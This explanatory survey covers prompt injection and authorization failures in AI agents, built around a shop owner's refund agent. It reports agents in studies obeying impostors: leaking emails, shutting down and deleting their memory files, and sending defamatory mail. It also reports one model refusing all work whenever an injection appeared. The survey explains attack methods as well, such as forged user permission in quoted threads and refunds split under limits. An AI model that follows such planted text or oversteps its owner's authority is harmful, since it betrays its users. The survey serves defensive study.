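Omar would like to write "settle the refund requests in the inbox." The number of refunds, the orders and the reasons are all in strangers' emails, so nobody can plan the work in detail without reading them. When a model must find a value in outside text, PAuth represents that value with a placeholder that matches nothing, so Omar would have to approve each refund himself.

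Tasks where the right steps depend on what the agent finds are more common in some types of work than in others. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks this way, but only 5% of its office tasks.

The usual reply is that the agent needs a few facts from the email and can get the rest elsewhere. Omar's agent could use the quarantined model to identify which existing order each email concerns and whether the customer reports damage. The amount and the card would come from the order records. An email could then influence whether a refund happens, but only within limits Omar chose beforehand.

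*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that use websites. A web page mixes the site's own buttons and menus with reviews, comments and advertisements from outsiders. The paper's system replaces each outside element with a placeholder, such as "user comment", before the agent sees the page. The agent can ask a quarantined model about an element, but the answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list.

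They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 tasks across ten websites built for the purpose. Half the tasks required information from the hidden elements. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did with the full page in view, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test on a strengthened version of the WASP benchmark, no attacks succeeded.

GitLab, a real site for software projects, was harder because an agent can't answer a question like "What new feature is this issue requesting?" with a number or a date. In such cases, Nikolić and colleagues let the agent request free text if the user approved it first. The agents then did as well as undefended ones, but the protection in these cases depends on the user noticing a malicious passage.

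This approach also depends on correct labels. The researchers assume that honest site owners will mark outside content, which took them 15 to 30 rules per site. If an owner doesn't, a language model can infer the labels from the page's structure with all the text removed. The model labeled Reddit almost perfectly but missed about a tenth of the untrusted element types on GitLab, any of which could carry an injection straight to the agent.

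### Labels that spread

Any result that draws on untrusted data is itself labeled untrusted, so these labels tend to accumulate until the agent can't do much. In Costa and colleagues' tests, enforcing the rules on a basic agent reduced its completion of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0% and of banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%. With FIDES, which keeps untrusted data out of the context when possible, completion was 47.6% for Slack tasks and 52.5% for banking tasks.

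Some of the remaining failures were mistakes by the model. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the agent fetched the list of channels anyway, which brought untrusted data into its context. Better models should make fewer mistakes like this.

However, many of the banking failures were intended. Those tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, but reading the file removes the trust that a payment needs. The system can't know that the user wrote the file without evidence of who wrote it. For email, Costa and colleagues mention that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. A message verified as coming from Omar could then have a better label than one from a stranger. Labels therefore don't replace identity checks, and they are probably only as reliable as the evidence of who wrote each item.

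Finer labels also help. An order record might contain a price that Omar set and a note that the customer typed. If the whole record gets one label, the price becomes untrusted because of the note. FIDES can label the two fields separately, but this takes more work to set up. Someone might mark the whole record as trusted to save that work, but this would give an attacker's note the same standing as Omar's price.

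### False data without any instruction

An attacker may not need to give the agent an instruction. If a refund depends on whether the customer reports damage, he can buy a kettle and falsely write that it arrived broken. The quarantined model correctly returns "yes", and he gets his $40 back. Shops faced this kind of fraud long before they used agents, and no label or answer type can detect it, because the system is working as designed.

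An injection can also corrupt the answer itself. Nikolić and colleagues assume that an attacker can make the quarantined model return any answer of the permitted type, and they describe two ways to exploit this. The attacker can skew a total, for example with a product review containing an instruction to report every review as positive. The attacker can also get the agent to choose the wrong item from a list, which the researchers call selection hijacking. They found examples of selection hijacking in their own tests on GitLab.

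Their system limits the first attack by running a separate query on each review, so a hostile review can distort only its own result. An attacker would have to write a large share of the reviews to change the overall result. For the second attack, they suggest checking all the candidates in parallel and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. If Omar asks the agent to refund "the customer with the broken kettle" and two emails fit, the agent should ask him which one he meant.

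PAuth has a similar weakness. One of its test tasks asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend." The slice finds an incoming payment of 10.00 and sends the money back to whoever made it. The agent can't redirect the refund, but the slice doesn't check that the sender is the friend, so another person who had paid the same amount might receive it. Progent puts this kind of problem outside its scope, since an attack that stays within the task's permissions doesn't break any rule.

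Nikolić and colleagues recommend adding rules for each action and asking the user to confirm sensitive ones. In the shop, Omar could review any customer's second claim in a month, but the man with the undamaged kettle would still get $40 for his first claim.

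## Can a model tell who is entitled to give it orders?

To decide whose instructions count, a model has to recognize Omar, notice when somebody else uses his name, and know how far his permission extends. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Kodathala's nine scenarios, is the most detailed record of live agents in this position. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using six OpenClaw agents and trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a Discord chat server, and a shell where it could run any command. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The other four, including Ash and Jarvis, ran on Kimi K2.5.

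### The copied display name

One researcher kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID didn't match Chris's and refused again.

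Still using the name "Chris", the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash. Ash couldn't access the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had recorded, and it accepted the researcher as its owner because of the display name and tone. It complied with a request to shut down its system. It also deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of the people it had dealt with. The researcher then changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same trick to make Ash email a defamatory accusation to its whole mailing list.

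In the first channel, Ash could compare the ID with one it had already seen. In the second, the ID was presumably still visible, but Ash had no record of which ID belonged to Chris. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's instructions, which they consider a partial fix that works only on Discord. The model could still fail to check the ID, whereas a gateway can compare two IDs on every message with one line of code.

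### Strangers who didn't pretend

The researchers often got what they wanted without impersonating anyone. Doug and Mira listed files, ran commands and transferred data for people who had no authority over them, as long as the request didn't look harmful. Ash gave a researcher who wasn't its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine unrelated ones. The researcher had accused Ash of a privacy breach, claimed time was running out, and specified the exact columns the file should have.

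The agent Jarvis refused when a researcher asked for a Social Security number that appeared in an email. When the researcher asked for the contents of the emails instead, Jarvis returned them with the number included. The agents seem to have relied more on how a request looked than on whether the person making it was entitled to the result.

When a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although they ran on the same model. Doug later warned Mira that the request was social engineering, and Mira said it would stop complying. The exchange is encouraging, but their different responses mean that an operator who tests an agent once learns fairly little about what the same model will do next time.

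Many attacks failed. One agent refused more than 14 variations of a fake-authority attack, including encoded instructions, instructions inside an image, and tags that imitated system commands. The agent Jarvis wouldn't edit email records directly on the server, even after someone argued at length that its builders must have intended it to. Another agent refused to forge the sender of an email.

One of these successes relied on a weak check. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents rejected the story. They then asked the Discord account whether it was really Andy, and treated its "yes" as proof. An impostor would also have said yes, so if Andy really had lost his account, the agents would have gone on obeying the impostor.

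Case studies like these show that an attack can work, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say they weren't estimating failure rates. Several of them had failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Kodathala later reconstructed all 11 case studies and ran them on six models. Only one of the six attempted the dangerous call in the identity case. Across the seven cases he classifies as authorization failures, models attempted the dangerous call in 6 of 42 model-case pairings. But a reconstruction probably loses much of the pressure that built up over a long live conversation, so the real risk could be higher.

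### Refusal rates across models

Kodathala's larger test used eight scenarios adapted from the same incidents. Two of them involve a poisoned document that the model retrieves. He gave 15 models the tools to do the damage and ran every scenario five times, at different settings for the randomness of the output. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous call in any of the five runs.

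Claude Fable 5 refused all eight. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused six, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused four. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash refused three, or 38%, the lowest score among the models he tested fully. (Qwen3 Max refused one of four before its provider's rate limits cut the test short.)

Scoring by the worst of five runs is appropriate when an attacker can retry, but it overstates the danger of a single message. A model that attempts the call in 13% of runs has about a 50% chance of attempting it at least once in five. Each scenario is also worth 12.5 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

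A more serious limitation is that the test contained no requests from the owner, so a model that refused everybody would have scored 100%. We therefore can't tell how much of the caution the test measured comes from recognizing who is asking.

Kodathala's small AgentDojo run suggests that this matters. Fable 5 resisted all 20 injections and completed every task when there was no attack, but it completed none of the user's tasks when an injection was present. Gemini 3 Flash also resisted all 20 and still completed 60% of the user's tasks. If Omar's agent behaved as Fable 5 did, an attacker who couldn't steal money could still stop the agent's work by sending it an obvious injection.

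Kodathala also tried spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognize it. With spotlighting, two of the 20 injections succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash. That is too few to show that the technique does harm, but it didn't help.

Another of his tests hid one instruction to send data out in the middle of a harmless log, and varied the log's length.

| Model | 500 tokens | 4,000 | 16,000 | 48,000 |
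|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Refused | Attempted | Refused | Refused |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Refused | Attempted | Attempted | Attempted |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Attempted | Attempted | Attempted | Attempted |
| Qwen3 235B | Attempted | Attempted | Attempted | Attempted |

Kodathala reads this as evidence that some models get worse as the context grows, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly fits that description. Two models failed at every length, one never failed, and Gemini 3 Flash failed once in the middle, which looks like chance. It would be unwise to assume that an agent that refuses an instruction in a short test will also refuse it in a long working session, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

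### Does a better model cost more?

Kodathala found that more expensive models weren't more likely to refuse. Opus 4.8, the most expensive model he tested, cost about 20 times as much per case as the cheapest and still failed half the scenarios. But Mellafe Zuvic reports that, in the companion sweep of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized call at a mean rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagships.

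These results conflict less than they seem to. Mellafe Zuvic counts GLM-5.2 as a flagship, with a rate of 0.087, but in Kodathala's test it cost about a seventeenth as much as Opus 4.8, so a developer's best model may be cheap. The cheaper group in the sweep also includes GPT-4o mini, an old model that attempted the call every time. Some flagships had high rates too, and Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for either mean. A model's price and label are poor guides, so an operator should look up or test the particular model.

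The wording of the attack can matter as much as the model. The sweep used task-shaped injections like those tried on mistral-large. In separate paired tests, this wording raised GLM-4.7's attempt rate from 28.3% to 100% and Gemma 3 12B's from zero to 57.1%. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, attempted the call in 52% of English trials with task-shaped injections and 4% of Spanish ones. Mellafe Zuvic warns that this difference may come partly from formatting problems in his setup.

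### Injection results from system cards

Developers also publish injection results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic's are unusually detailed. The figures below come from its 2026 cards and a late-2025 benchmark, as reported by Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

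| Model | Type of attack | Tries | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | In a restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Through a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
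| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's indirect-injection benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | The same benchmark | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

The last four rows can be compared directly, but the others come from different tests. In those four rows, Opus 5 is much harder to attack than its predecessor or its competitors. Results for Opus 4.6 alone range from 0% to 78.6%, so a single figure for a model's resistance to injection is nearly meaningless without the setting and the number of tries.

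The setting mattered for Opus 4.8 as well. According to VentureBeat, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. In a browser, the figure was about 31% before safeguards, on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but a model that fell for 2.3% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of resisting all 129.

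Retrying helps an attacker less than it would if every try had the same independent chance of success. At 17.8% per try against Opus 4.6, nearly every target would then have fallen within 25 tries, but about a fifth survived 200. The model apparently resists every attack in some situations and fails quickly in others. An attacker who keeps writing to Omar's agent may therefore never succeed, but he can look for a situation in which the agent is weak.

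### Forging the user's permission

These benchmarks mostly test whether outside text can make a model act against its user's wishes. A subtler attack makes it look as if the user has already agreed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested this on an email assistant in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. The user asked it only to read or summarize messages, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway.

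The ordinary test emails, which only asserted that somebody had authorized a reply, worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than 1% of the time. Another copy of the same model then wrote the attacks, with access to the assistant's instructions and an analysis of each failed attempt. With three independent runs of up to 15 tries per scenario, it succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios. In 61.4% of cases, the first email was enough.

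The most effective trick was to put a forged message from the user in the quoted thread below an ordinary email. In one example, the assistant flagged the email as an injection when it lacked the forged message. With the message added, the assistant reasoned that the user had "explicitly stated" the permission, although the words had arrived in a stranger's email. The best emails also worked on models they hadn't been written for, succeeding 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

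The setup made this easier. The assistant's instructions told it to send email whenever it judged this appropriate and not to ask the user first, though asking is the best response to a doubtful claim. The forbidden action was also mild, usually a routine confirmation, and models may well be more careful when $900 is at stake. Still, the jump from under 1% to 96.7% on the same model shows that a test with fixed attacks reveals little about how a model will handle a determined attacker.

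Models also misjudged the limits of real permission when nobody was attacking. In another experiment, a user let a colleague direct the assistant on certain matters, and the colleague then made requests outside those matters. With no earlier interaction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After the models had seen legitimate requests from the colleague, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%.

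Clear instructions helped even more. When one email thread combined a permitted internal task with an unapproved message to an outsider, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the message in 6% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. Once the user had said that outside communication needed approval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never sent the message, and GPT-5.2 sent it in 12% of scenarios. Omar can therefore improve his agent's judgment considerably by writing down what strangers and staff may not ask for.

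### Classifiers that screen the text

If the main model makes such mistakes, a separate classifier might catch the attack before it reaches the model. Kodathala ran a content-safety classifier on his eight attacks, and it flagged four. The attacks asked for unauthorized actions in ordinary language, so they often contained no harmful wording to detect.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, on 4,200 pairs of emails, with one clause differing in each pair. One email might say that the assistant "has been pre-authorized to send acknowledgment emails", and the other that an automated reply would be fine. They measured how often a detector gave an email with the false claim a higher score than a neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59.

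The detectors were unlikely to succeed because they saw only the email, and whether the claim is false depends on what the user said. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reviewers do see the user's request, so neither test measures how often those reviewers make mistakes. The tests do show that scanning incoming text for signs of an attack is a poor way to check authority.

Training a model against injection didn't solve the problem either, at least in an older model. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2%. On a different set of 4,300 injections written by people, neither version sent anything, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them as suspicious, while the original reported 89.8%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suspect that the training taught the model to ignore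 crude attack patterns but not to consider what the user had permitted.

### The argument that the weakness is permanent

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nobody may ever fully fix prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers try to add the distinction between instructions and data afterwards, through training and labels. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises developers to use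 deterministic safeguards to limit what the system can do.

The argument is a good reason to doubt that training will ever provide a guarantee. But it doesn't establish how often a model will fail, and a system with no hard boundary can fail very rarely. Human employees have no such boundary either, and shops let them issue refunds within limits.

Shapira and colleagues also call injection a structural feature of these systems and give the copied display name as an example. The example seems poor, because Ash received an ordinary instruction in a chat message and misidentified the sender. Checking the user ID would have stopped the attack without requiring the model to separate instructions from data.

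Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a different argument, which would hold even if a model separated instructions from data perfectly. Take the claim that Omar approved a $900 refund. It might be true or false, and suppose that everything the agent can see, including whatever it has managed to verify, is the same in both cases. The agent must then behave the same way in both. If it pays with probability p, then:

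```text
chance of paying when the claim is false   =  p
chance of refusing when the claim is true  =  1 - p
sum of the two error rates                 =  1
```

Reducing one error rate raises the other, and at least one of the two must be 50% or higher. No amount of intelligence helps, because the information needed to settle the question is missing.

The proof is correct and carefully scoped. It applies only if the two cases look identical to the agent. If the agent can consult a trusted record of Omar's approvals, the cases no longer look identical and the result doesn't hold. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect that there will always be some claims an agent can't check, because an attacker can keep inventing new ones. This prediction about deployments is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

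The result also applies to anything that has to decide, including a person or a gateway. A gateway without a record of the approval can't tell whether the claim is true any better than the model can. It refuses the request, so it will sometimes turn away a valid one. The theorem is therefore a reason to get better evidence, and doesn't by itself favor a gateway over a model.

It also doesn't imply that an agent must keep falling for attacks, despite the paper's title. An agent that always refuses unverified claims has p = 0 and never pays a forger. Whether it should always refuse depends on the harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a wrongly refused refund costs Omar $10 in staff time and goodwill, and a wrongly paid one costs $900. Refusing is then cheaper on average if more than about 1.1% of such claims are false (10 divided by 910). The agent should clearly refuse a large refund to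 an unfamiliar account. When someone asks to confirm an appointment, a wrong refusal may do more harm than a wrong reply, so the agent should probably just reply. It can also ask Omar, which makes the claim verifiable but adds a short delay.

### What better models can fix

Many of the failures in these tests were avoidable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have noticed that the user's supposed permission was part of an email from somebody else, and refused to rely on it. The theorem doesn't rule out a later model doing this every time. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 shows that training can still remove many of the remaining mistakes.

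That 2.0% is not, however, the chance that Opus 5 misjudges who is in charge. Only 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's benchmark, yet the model tried to make the dangerous call in four of Kodathala's eight scenarios. Part of the difference arises because he counted a scenario as a failure if the model failed in any of five runs. But his scenarios also included requests that look like normal work and come from the wrong person, which is a different problem from a hostile instruction on a web page. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's forged-permission attacks were also tested on models older than Opus 5, so they don't show how it would perform.

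Low success rates also add up for an agent that anyone can write to. If 1,000 attackers each made 15 tries at a separate target and 2.0% of them succeeded, there would be about 20 successful attacks. That could be tolerable if each one sent an unnecessary email, but not if each one transferred $900.

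## What happens when an injected instruction runs under the user's own authority?

Omar logs in, signs a message and asks his agent to summarize the email about order 1182. The email contains an attacker's instruction to refund $150, and the agent proposes the refund. The signature on Omar's message is valid, the session belongs to him, and his role allows refunds, so every identity check correctly passes and the instruction runs with Omar's authority.

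*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "instruction integrity" to mean that every action must trace back to an instruction from the authenticated user, not to injected content. No identity check provides this. Without a way to check it, the system can stop the refund only through a rule about its arguments, a record of where the data came from, or a person who reviews the call.

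Even a perfect record of what the user asked for may not show whether an action is authorized. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that the same reply to an email is improper if the user asked for a summary but proper if the user told the agent to confirm receipt of finished contracts. Attackers can exploit requests that permit such actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which the harmful actions were related to the agent's existing task. For example, an agent sorting email might get an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Marking messages as read is part of sorting email, so the user's permission for the task probably covers the attack too.

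### The banking test

Kodathala tested this situation on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the user and the injection share one principal. He ran two models on 20 pairs of user tasks and injections in each condition. The gateway's main rule was a list of known payees, which did not include an attacker's account that resembled a real payee's.

| Model | Condition | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
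|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | No defense | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Gateway | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No defense | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gateway | 0% | 80% | 40% |

The attack success rate was already zero, so the gateway couldn't lower it. It did block seven calls that served the attacker: payments, changes that redirected scheduled transfers to his account, and two password changes. Kodathala attributes the blocks to the payee list rather than to identity, and says any fixed policy with the same list would have blocked the same calls. But a password change has no payee, so some other rule presumably stopped those two.

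It's also odd that models with an attack success rate of zero made seven such calls. Perhaps the calls didn't meet the benchmark's definition of a successful attack, or the models made them only in the runs with the gateway. Twenty pairs are too few to settle much, since a model that followed 14% of these injections would still have about a 5% chance of resisting all 20.

The fall from 100% to 80% came from one refusal, of a legitimate first payment to a new payee. If one refusal accounts for 20 points, there were only about five tasks, which is too few to predict that Omar would lose a fifth of his own. But any list of known payees will have this problem, because honest new suppliers are missing from it, just as attackers are.

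### Refunds that stay below the ceiling

A payee list doesn't limit how often the agent pays. Suppose Omar's gate allows refunds of up to $200 to the original card and checks each call separately. The attacker has bought one $40 kettle. He sends six emails in one day, and each gets the agent to refund $150 on order 1182. The gate approves every call, and he receives $900, which it would have refused as a single payment. An idempotency key doesn't help if the runtime issues a new key for each email.

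Kodathala acknowledges that permitted calls can add up to harm in this way. The usual remedy is for the gateway to remember earlier calls. In a later paper, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, use a policy that limits both the number and the total amount of actions within a period, so that nobody can avoid an approval threshold by splitting a large payment. Omar could choose among several limits of this kind:

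| Limit | Effect on the six refunds | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No order gets back more than the customer paid | Refuses all six | Make false damage claims on many orders |
| $200 per customer per month | Allows one | Open more customer accounts |
| Five refunds per hour | Allows all six if he spreads them out | Steal slowly |
| $500 per day for the whole shop | Allows three | Take another $450 tomorrow |

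The first limit is the best because it targets what is wrong with these refunds, while the others only restrict the size or speed of the loss. The daily limit also lets the attacker hurt other customers. Once he has taken $450, the shop can refund only $50 to everyone else that day. In Kodathala's gateway, refused calls don't count toward the rate limit, so an attacker can't use it up with requests that fail. However, the gateway counts calls within fixed periods, so with a limit of five per hour, an agent could make five refunds at 10:59 and five more at 11:00.

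The operator also has to decide how to count a call whose outcome is unknown. If the payment provider stops responding during a call, the money may or may not have moved. *Agenra* (2026), a language for rules that depend on earlier calls, counts every attempt it admits and never restores the allowance. This protects Omar's money, but an outage could use up the day's refund allowance without paying anyone.

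An agent that doesn't know whether a call worked may also try again. If the retry gets a new token, Ann still gets two refunds even though each token works only once. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes attaching a budget to the action itself, so that getting another token doesn't permit another refund.

### Harm from different kinds of calls

Counting calls works if the harmful ones are all of the same kind. But an attack can combine different operations, such as reading a file and forwarding a message. *AGATE* (2026) calls this a compositional attack, in which each operation can be legitimate and the harm depends on their order, arguments and authorization.

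In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a vendor's note gets the agent to put raw invoice rows in the attachment, report.csv, and the agent then asks for approval to send it. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a check on that call alone would find nothing wrong.

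Their monitor records where each file came from. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the sources of everything that went into it:

```text
sources(new file) ⊇ sources(input 1) ∪ sources(input 2) ∪ ...
```

Before the agent sends report.csv, the monitor can trace the file to the raw rows and check this against the user's restriction. Legitimate totals come from the raw rows too, so the monitor must also consider how the agent made the file. It returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown.

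The monitor detected 107 of 120 scripted violations. It caught 69 of the 80 that required it to connect several steps, compared with 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. They also used it as a gate for two small agents. One, running on Llama 3.1 8B, carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 attack runs without the gate and in 6 with it. The number of legitimate tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120.

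These results depend on complete logs. With some events missing from the log, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 multi-step violations. Because the gate also blocked every "unknown", the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate tasks. An operator whose tools don't report everything they do should expect results closer to these lower figures.

### Who should write the rules?

Someone has to specify an agent's permissions, such as that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, or that the auditor gets only totals. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) sorts agent defenses by where these permissions come from. A model generates them, other software derives them, or the user sets them in advance or approves them as the agent works. The main dispute is over letting a model generate them.

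Mellafe Zuvic keeps all model output out of the policy. *Agenra* applies a similar rule to the agent, which may request actions but can't change the policy or issue approvals. With these restrictions, the attacker can't persuade the model to add him to a list of payees. He can still get anything the standing rules allow, including a $40 refund on order 1182 when Omar only asked for a summary.

The strict approach also takes a lot of work. *NOMOS* (2026) objects that if people must write and maintain every gate, the bottleneck moves from the model to the policy engineer. A gate without judgment also enforces mistakes as written, so if Omar types 2000 when he means 200, it will allow a $2,000 refund.

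The other side lets a model derive a narrow permission from the trusted request, as Progent does. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) argues that people's instructions often reveal what they want to allow, so a permission assistant could greatly reduce how many decisions they have to make. It adds that the inference must itself resist attack. If the model reads only Omar's request when it drafts the permission, the attacker's email can't influence the draft. A request for a summary would yield no permission to issue refunds, so the injected refund would fail even though Omar's role allows refunds.

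The drawback is that a model may read more permission into a request than the user gave. When Anthropic tested Claude Code's reviewer on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user had authorized, the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

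| Source of the permission | Attack it still admits | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A person, in advance | Anything the standing rules allow, whatever the current task | Writing and updating every rule; new payees have to wait |
| A model that reads only the trusted request | Actions the model wrongly reads into the request | Some valid calls fail; somebody has to keep outside text away from the model |
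| A model that revises the rules as it works | Changes that an attacker's text suggested | Someone has to approve every change that widens them |

In *ActGov* (2026), a model proposes the policy, and a verifier searches for any case the policy would allow but a fixed security requirement forbids. This check catches many bad drafts, but someone still has to write the requirements.

A simpler compromise would be to run a call only if Omar's standing rules and the permission the model drafts for the current task both allow it. The model's draft could then block a call but never authorize one that Omar's rules forbid. This won't help much if Omar writes "settle the refund requests in the inbox", because any useful permission for that task has to include refunds.

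Users could also write the rules themselves, but they may not want to decide much in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant. The 35 who wrote their own rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

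### What an approver needs to see

Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval to protect anything. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly the action that runs. They compare the second condition with European rules for remote payments, under which the payer sees the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the confirmation code.

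If Omar's approval covers "the refund on order 1182" but not the amount, a compromised agent can show him $40 and then request $900. To prevent this, the gateway should store the proposed call, build the approval screen from it, and run only that stored call. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly requires that the call, its protected fields and its effects all be authorized for the same exact action. Kodathala and colleagues could measure whether existing software ran the approved call in eight cases, and in four of them the call that ran could differ from the one the person had approved.

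An approval should also expire and work only once. Suppose Omar approves Ann's $40 refund on Monday, but the payment provider is down. On Tuesday, a colleague sends her a new kettle instead. If the approval is still valid on Thursday, the agent can use it to refund her anyway. If Omar wants to approve a series of similar payments, Kodathala and colleagues would let him leave particular arguments open within a stated limit, for a fixed number of uses and until a fixed date.

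Seeing a call's exact arguments isn't always enough for a user to make a good decision. Omar might approve a $150 refund to the original card because the amount and the card both look normal. He would be more likely to notice the problem if the screen also showed his request ("summarize the email"), the $40 price of the order, and the total the shop will have refunded if the call goes through.

Hossain and colleagues tested this idea on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests were harmful.

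| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information seems to help, but the benefit of the last step is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on several intermediate steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two screens.

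### Approval by habit

The volunteers in that study had a reason to pay attention, since half the requests were harmful. In ordinary work, most approval prompts are for safe actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account. The high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a careful person would also approve nearly all safe commands.

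In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated reviewer the default, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user would. The difference between 13.6% and 89% is probably too large for these two facts to explain fully. But the commands were obviously dangerous, so the comparison may not hold for an ordinary-looking refund, where the reviewer would have to know whether the customer is owed the money.

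Other studies describe similar behavior. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. An agent that treats repeated approvals as growing trust may therefore be learning from its user's fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. (Some reports involved both.)

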